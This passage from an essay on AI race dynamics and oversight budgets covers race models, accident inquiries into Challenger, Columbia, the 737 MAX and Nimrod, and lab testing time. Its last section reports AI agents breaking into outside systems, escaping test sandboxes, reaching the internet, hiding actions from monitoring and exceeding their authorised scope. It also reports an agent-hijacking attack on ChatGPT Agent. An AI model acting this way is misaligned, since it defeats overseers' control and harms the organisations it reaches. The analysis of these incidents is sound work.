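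Secrecy looks even more harmful when the race has no end. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the firms can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold for capability rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

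If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, neither will race indefinitely, and in equilibrium the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The 2013 model cannot capture this effect because its teams choose once and never react to one another.

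But the risk needed to make restraint profitable can be very high. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety advances half as fast as AI development at top speed. Slowing to match safety would cut their growth by 10 percentage points. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms would then do better by slowing down only if racing carried an effective disaster hazard of at least 10% a year. The firms in this example count only their own lost profits, and they would hold back at a much lower risk if they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

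### Budgets that must cover both speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a team can be as safe as it likes by giving up speed, but real companies have limited money and staff to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In this model, dividing the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk.

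They also found that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why executives warn about AI and ask for rules but keep building, without assuming that any of them is insincere.

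In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same threshold. Below it, extra resources can make the result safer because firms spend some of them on safety, while above it they make the result more dangerous. Restricting resources could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry, though the model doesn't establish whether the present industry is below the threshold.

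Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate how much of the pressure comes from the contest itself and how much from harm that falls on others. In his model, three labs hold safety effort fixed and choose how much compute to put into capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule on the share of compute that goes to research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison illustrates a mechanism and doesn't estimate the actual danger.

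When Gan removes the contest for first place from his model but still has each lab bear only its share of the risk, more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability disappears. That figure depends on which of the two forces he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The contest matters a good deal in either case, but these shares don't measure the public's losses, because the model counts only what the labs themselves stand to lose.

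A single cautious company can still do some good. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's analysis, when one lab adopts the common pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls less than it would if a rule held every lab to that pace.

Better safety technology doesn't necessarily reduce the danger, because competitors may respond by taking bigger risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that choose whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. Suppose a state uses a modest version with a 5% chance of disaster and avoids a powerful version with a 40% chance. Research then lowers the powerful version's risk to 15%, and the state decides it is now worth using. The state's chance of disaster has tripled, even though the powerful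 version has become safer. If research had lowered that version's risk to 3%, switching to it would have reduced the danger. An AI company that used a better monitor to justify a shorter test would be making the same kind of trade.

### How people behave in a small race

All of these results are deduced from assumed payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paired participants in a race and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

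The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. However, a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so.

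The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players in a pair had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment is modest evidence for the race models' assumption that people cut corners in response to rivals who do, but it provides no evidence about how often companies do this.

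### The race to the top

Competition can also reward caution. Customers may avoid a supplier they don't trust, and researchers may refuse to work for one. An insurer that charged more for poorly tested systems would make developers pay now for the risk of later harm, offsetting some of what they save by cutting oversight. A regulator could do the same with fines.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market-like forces push others to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He "sometimes" sees a similar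 effect with customers and the media. Safety techniques can also spread once a company publishes them.

This is a chief executive's account of his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how often rivals changed their practices. It is still plausible, because a few hundred sought-after researchers can matter a great deal to a frontier company. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race on capabilities as well as on safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety standard is still inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

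Customers can discipline a careless developer only if they find out. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a race model in which unsafe developers are caught with some probability, after which nobody uses their products. For example, two careful companies that share a market worth 1 per round and each spend 0.1 on precautions earn 0.4 each. If one cuts its precautions and moves 1.5 times as fast as the other, it gets 60% of the market unless it is caught. Staying careful is more profitable when the chance of being caught is more than one in three. This calculation counts only the income from each round. If finishing first also brought a large prize, the chance of detection would have to be higher to keep companies careful.

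Recruits and customers can see a company's published policies and outside evaluators, but they can't easily tell whether it has halved the time its reviewers spend on each flagged transcript. A company could therefore compete sincerely on the visible parts of oversight while cutting the rest. Insurers would need the same inside information to set a fair price. Insurance also gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because neither a company nor its insurer can pay out more than it has. Amodei himself doesn't think the market is enough and wants legislation in addition to existing liability law.

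Part of his case holds because the race models exaggerate the conflict between safety and speed. In the 2013 model, every precaution reduces performance. In practice, some checks help a developer go faster, such as a test that exposes a faulty reward signal before it ruins a long training run, and competition gives the developer a reason to keep them. It gives no such reason to keep checks for rare or hidden behaviour that customers never encounter. Even these checks need not slow capability research if they use other resources, such as compute that would have served customers, as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

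The assumption of a single winner is harder to judge. Several companies now sell frontier models, and a customer or researcher who loses confidence in one can move to another. That is much closer to Fudenberg and Koh's continuing business than to a race for one prize, and it gives a company time to benefit from a good reputation. But if AI-driven research let a company turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, future customers would matter less than being first. A company that believed, even wrongly, that its next model might settle the race would have a reason to cut checks while building it, which is when the results of its earlier checks are going out of date.

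## What happened when spaceflight and aviation cut their checks

The harm from cutting oversight is better documented in spaceflight and aviation than in AI, where companies haven't been racing for long. After a fatal accident, investigators read internal memos, question staff and trace budgets back over many years. Several of these inquiries found that an organisation had cut its checks, or failed to repeat them, before people died. These cases are relevant to the claim that such cuts do more harm while a system is changing, although every one of the disasters also had other causes.

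### Challenger and the "operational" shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners had realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference that NASA managers held with the booster's manufacturer the night before the launch.

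NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, then lost safety, reliability and quality staff, and headquarters reorganised its offices and transferred people, apparently in the belief that routine flights needed less checking. The commissioners rejected this reasoning, because the shuttle still had little flight history and more frequent flights produced more anomalies to track. When Challenger took off, NASA had not yet entered an O-ring problem from the previous mission into its tracking system.

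The chapter gives no total for the staff cut, but it does describe what remained at headquarters, where the chief engineer had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, or about a third of one full-time job between them. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring its centres to report flight-safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole programme. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had submitted that change, and later said the old requirements were not productive in the operational phase.

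Meanwhile, NASA kept changing how it prepared the boosters. Workers at the Kennedy Space Center stopped inspecting O-rings on site, switched to a different putty and reused more of the casings, and a new contractor took over assembly. NASA also doubled the leak-test pressure on the type of joint that later failed, from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The test sometimes blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. The first nine flights had one O-ring anomaly in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half had one. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said that the data "just jumps off the page at you" when properly assembled, and that his staff already had it.

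Nobody assembled the evidence. In 1985 the booster project even told the head of NASA's spaceflight office that a higher test pressure would reduce erosion in a second joint, at the nozzle. NASA had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

The Rogers Commission found that a working safety programme might have prevented the Challenger accident. The O-ring episode supports the argument about timing, since procedures changed while NASA had fewer people to compare results from before and after the change. But staff numbers may not have been the main obstacle. At both Marshall and Kennedy, safety offices answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check, and a larger office in the same position might have raised no more concerns.

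### Columbia and a decade of economies

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in the left wing 82 seconds after launch, and superheated air entered through it during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the foam.

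NASA had strengthened its safety offices after Challenger, but by 1991 it was looking for savings again, partly because it was seen as having overreacted. Over the following decade the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power and a similar share of its workforce, while NASA as a whole lost 13% of its purchasing power.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
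| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | 40% |
| NASA's own staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | 55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | 90% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | 42% |

In 1995, an internal review concluded that NASA could remove 5,900 more people without compromising safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes this as just under 13% of the workforce, but by the Board's own yearly figures it was about 23%. These workforce totals cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they don't measure the cut in checking. A better indication is that NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, according to the Board's chapter on organisational causes.

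The justification was much the same as before Challenger. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that could fly with considerably less NASA oversight. The agency's own safety advisory panel replied that calling the shuttle "mature" smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was dismantling the system in which contractor and government teams checked each other's work. NASA still handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996. The contract required the company to meet safety standards before earning performance fees, but it also let the company keep 35% of whatever it saved.

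Safety staff were in a weak position to object, because the shuttle programme paid for them. Each programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so its managers decided how much checking they wanted and could buy less when money was short. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, had criticised this arrangement in 1990. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety at the same time, and also had to assess his own activities independently. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

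Schedule pressure came from the International Space Station, which was $4 billion over budget by 2001. The White House made the station's expansion conditional on better performance from NASA, and the test became the launch of Node 2, a connecting module, due on 19 February 2004. Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure while every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). During Columbia's flight, managers refused to have the damaged wing photographed. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and the managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

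The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered whether budget cuts had endangered the shuttle and wrote that "there is no straightforward answer". A 1994 review had found that the early savings came mainly from greater efficiency. In November 1996 the safety panel, which had been very critical a year earlier, concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. By 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding risk management. NASA stopped the staff cuts in 2000, but the Board judged that the programme was "operating too close to too many margins" when Columbia flew. Experienced engineers had left, and NASA could not replace them just by hiring, so reversing a cut may not quickly restore what it removed.

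### A late change to the 737 MAX

The shuttle was old hardware that NASA treated as settled. Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to a new AI model, because engineers gave software more control over the plane late in development and the safety assessment did not fully reflect the change. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020).

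The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). An amended certificate lets a manufacturer rely on earlier approvals for the unchanged parts of a design, which saves a great deal of repeated testing.

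The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, altered its handling when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor, one for the wing's angle to the oncoming air and one for acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

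In early 2016, flight tests revealed a handling problem at low speed as well. Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and removed the acceleration requirement. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate this more powerful version repeatedly. The assessment that Boeing had given the FAA still described the 0.6-degree version. Boeing's simulator tests had also shown pilots the stabiliser movement without the other alarms that a broken sensor would trigger. In both crashes, MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

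Some of the people who needed to know about the change did not. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the expansion in November 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group responsible for training. In 2022 a jury acquitted the more senior pilot of fraud. Airline pilots knew least, because the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing still expected them to recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the congressional investigation found faulty assumptions about response times. Some people inside Boeing were worried about MCAS, but the company dismissed their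 concerns or dealt with them inadequately, according to AirInsight (2020).

Competition contributed to the failures at Boeing. Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, the A320neo, and Boeing responded by cutting costs and holding to its production timetable, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had also promised that pilots of earlier 737s wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, and its contract with Southwest Airlines included a penalty of $1 million per aircraft if they did. Calling MCAS a major new function might have led to a training requirement, so it could have been expensive. JURIST also lists "conflicted representation" among the investigators' five main factors. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who then check their own employer.

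More money for checking might not have prevented these crashes. Extra reviewers working from the old assessment would have examined an earlier version of MCAS, which could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. They needed a rule that nobody could expand MCAS without reopening the assessment, and someone with the authority to enforce it.

### Nimrod and a reorganisation

An organisation can also disrupt its own checks by reorganising. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. Engineers had introduced this hazard in stages over about twenty years. The original design included the duct, a later version added another, and a further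 modification made in-flight refuelling permanent.

The Ministry of Defence had paid for work that could have found the problem. Between 2001 and 2005, its Nimrod team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced a "safety case", a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors. BAE Systems had left open more than 40% of the hazards it listed, and the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for three decades.

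During these years the ministry was trying to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20% while merging departments, moving responsibilities and outsourcing work. Haddon-Cave argued that the cuts drove the reorganisation, and that the two together distracted people from airworthiness. That is plausible, but there is no way to tell how much of the damage came from the cuts and how much from the constant reorganisation. The same is true of NASA in the 1990s.

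### Checking before a change

The chemical industry has a rule for this kind of problem, called management of change, which arose partly from a 1974 accident at Flixborough, England. The plant had no works engineer when workers removed a cracked reactor from a chain of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed or tested. The pipe ruptured two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

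The US version, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), dates from 1992 and covers plants that handle large quantities of especially dangerous chemicals. An employer there must have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before any such change, the procedure has to address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any revisions that operating procedures will need
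- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also update its safety records, and must train the affected workers before restarting the process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the old design specification.

Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would not have been a replacement in kind, so under a rule like this Boeing would have had to consider the effect on safety, correct the documents and train pilots before the aircraft entered service. Doubling the pressure of the shuttle's leak test would also have required a review. But the rule can't guarantee that a review is good, and the employer authorises its own changes, so a company determined to hurry can treat the review as a formality.

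In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator went further and advised that reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions can also trigger the procedure if they affect plant safety. A company that wants to halve its inspection team may then have to assess the cut as it would a new valve. A protected oversight budget would require something close to this of an AI developer. The exemption would be harder to apply to AI, because two models with the same test scores can behave very differently on whatever the tests left out, whereas valves that meet the same specification are interchangeable for most purposes.

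### How far the inquiries can be trusted

An accident inquiry starts with a disaster and looks back, so it can establish that a cut came first. It can't show how often cuts are followed by disasters, which a manager considering a cut needs to know. If 50 organisations reduce their checks and one has an accident, investigators will correctly report the reduction at that one, and nobody will study the other 49.

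Even Columbia's loss is weak evidence that the cuts made the shuttle more dangerous. In 1989, before the cuts began, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cited estimates that the shuttle was 97% to 99% reliable on each flight. The shuttle flew 88 times from its return to service in 1988 through Columbia's last flight. If flights were independent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle over that period was about 59% at 99% reliability (1 − 0.99^88) and about 93% at 97%. By those estimates, a second loss was more likely than not even if NASA had cut nothing.

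Investigators also know the outcome, which makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that some of its observations might be unrelated to the accident. Later books and articles don't necessarily add independent support. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, journalists and academics writing about Challenger have relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly confirmed its thesis.

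The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at organisations that had avoided disaster. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme in which the people responsible for safety requirements are separate from those who manage costs and schedules. The Board found it "relatively immune to budget pressures". It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force and faces no cost or schedule pressure of its own. Launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Some of that gap may come from differences in rockets and funding, and the Board chose these examples because they were successful. They are still better evidence for protecting a checking budget than another accident would be. However, they provide little evidence about timing, and none of the inquiries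 compared a cut made during a period of change with the same cut made during a stable one.

Unlike all these machines, AI can help redesign itself, which makes oversight harder. In the earlier cases, people had chosen and recorded nearly every change that investigators later traced. When AI writes most of a developer's code, changes arrive faster and fewer people understand each one. Oversight is easier in another respect because, unlike NASA with the shuttle, a developer can run thousands of tests on copies of a model, see it fail without losing it, and go back to an old version if the new one misbehaves.

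The managers' reasoning applies to AI development better than the accident rates do. NASA's leaders believed that the shuttle had matured and needed less checking, and did not think they were trading lives for money. The Nimrod team believed something similar about an aircraft with 30 years of service. An AI company that shortened its tests because its last five models had caused no serious harm would be making the same argument with less excuse, since its new model would have no service record.

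## Time for testing

A new AI model has no record of use, so what its developer knows about it on the first day of use comes almost entirely from tests run after training. Journalists reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for these tests. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or postponed parts of their work for between 11 days and about four months. The value of those delays depends on what testers can do with extra time that they couldn't do with extra people or machines.

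### What more time can find

Some harmful behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. At an hour per run, that would take one machine nearly three and a half years, but 1,000 machines could do it in 30 hours. A developer with enough compute can search for rare behaviour quickly, so a short test of this kind isn't necessarily weak.

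Other faults develop only over a long run. Suppose an agent keeps notes on its work, and after three weeks the notes have grown so long that it starts to overlook a safety instruction. If testers run a thousand copies for a week each, none will show the fault, and neither would a million. Testers can try to save time by giving a fresh agent three weeks' worth of invented notes, but that works only if they have already guessed that the notes cause the fault, and if the invented notes resemble real ones.

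Skilled testers also work in steps, with each finding suggesting where to look next, so doubling the team doesn't halve the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The CAISI team found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, the team found that an attacker could get past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

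Outside testers need even more time because they have to learn how a product works before they can attack it well. CAISI's team used early access to study the design and later attacked the version OpenAI had released, so the product probably shipped with both flaws.

After finding a fault, the developer has to repair it and then test the system again, because the repair has changed it. Suppose repairs take four days and retesting takes five. In a seven-day test period, engineers can't complete both steps for any fault. In 14 days they can do so for faults found by day 5, and in 60 days for faults found by day 51. A short test period can still protect people if the developer is willing to postpone the release when testers find a serious fault. If the launch date is fixed, the developer must either accept any fault found in the last nine days or patch it without fully testing the patch.

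### From months to days

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before releasing it that May. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for the most severe risks, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that this wasn't the best way to do them.

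The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for assessments that had once taken months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

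That reply is partly right. Automation does speed up the search for rare behaviour, and testers in 2025 could reuse methods that the testers of GPT-4 had to invent. But somebody has to know what to look for before writing an automated test. Nobody had known to look for a capability that took two months to discover, so an automated suite would have missed it until someone added a test for it.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. They may have been, but a developer can't establish that without testing the final version too, since small changes sometimes have large effects on behaviour.

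Both newspapers relied partly on anonymous insiders, and neither identified a harm that a longer test would have prevented. OpenAI defended the quality of its tests but did not deny that they had become shorter, so the shortening is fairly well established. It's less clear how far other companies did the same. NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* reports that AI researchers and other experts told CNBC in May 2025 that companies were taking shortcuts and skipping rigorous testing in pursuit of profit, but this is a general impression that includes no test lengths for any company.

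In July 2025 OpenAI chose more testing over speed when it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. The release was about a week away and had already been delayed by a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and didn't yet know how long that would take (Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* carried his statement in Greek). He explained that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so all the testing has to happen before release. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can do some of the testing after release, because it can withdraw and repair the model if users find a fault. The delay was also commercially awkward, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a competing open model the same day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

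### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's longest reported delay concerned Claude Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei is the source for both the length of the delay and the lost lead. In April, Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public. Outside testing continued during the delay, including METR's evaluation of an early version in March. A company can still use a model in its own research while holding it back from the public, so such a delay protects people from misuse more than it slows the development of the next model.

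OpenAI stopped more of its work, though for a shorter time, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models had tools that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then decided case by case which work could restart.

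The best-known part of this slowdown was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

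Parts of the slowdown lasted longer than two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. On 18 August a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This priority matters for an oversight budget because a pause that also stopped safety research would use up time without producing much evidence.

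Almost everything known about the August pause comes from OpenAI. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that the company wouldn't say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, told another outlet that things were still very far from normal.

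OpenAI also changed what happens when reviewers run out of time. Safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that the most serious kind of alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but the company's August post leaves it to the staff. Either way, the work stops if the check isn't finished in time, whereas under a fixed launch date it would go ahead regardless.

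Anthropic also had a smaller stoppage that summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A developer can therefore lose testing time because its test environments are unsafe, as well as because it is in a hurry.

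OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September and has ended. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Some news reports linked the pause to a different problem. Shortly before the pause became public, news had emerged that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

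OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training.

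So 11 days were enough to find serious faults that remained after the earlier slowdown, though perhaps not all of them. According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring detecting them, which does not rule out harder ways.

OpenAI published its account on 23 October, about three weeks after it resumed training, so outsiders could not question the published evidence before training restarted. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several vulnerabilities they found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production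 safeguards, but that neither had verified the repairs, so only the company had retested them.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had been available since the start of September. The test result apparently stopped the launch, as release tests are meant to do. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't tell how reliable the model had to be to pass.

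Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, from November to January, is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company had acted in advance "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, which he called substantial because US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and are even closer to each other. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

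Research and product launches continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models despite their leaders' calls to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that by the end of the month Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep pace. Anthropic had also postponed one frontier model's full internal deployment, meaning its use across the company's own work. For a model that could help build its successor, that postponement may matter more than either of the other delays, but Anthropic's announcement, as Reuters reported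 it, didn't give its length.

### The waiting period

According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's 14-day trial covers only models that advance the frontier and bars the company from using them for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, which is sensible because researchers can't study a model they aren't allowed to run, and a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in the company's defences.

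Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 60 days. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, so this interval is plausible, though not every new model advances the frontier. A 14-day wait takes up 23% of each cycle. During the wait, the company's capability researchers keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

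Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would have a much larger effect. With a 60-day wait, each model would become available just as its successor finished training, so capability research would always be one generation behind. A 90-day wait would put it two generations behind half the time.

| Wait after training | Share of a 60-day cycle | Average age of the best model available for capability research | Most generations possible in a year |
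|---|---|---|---|
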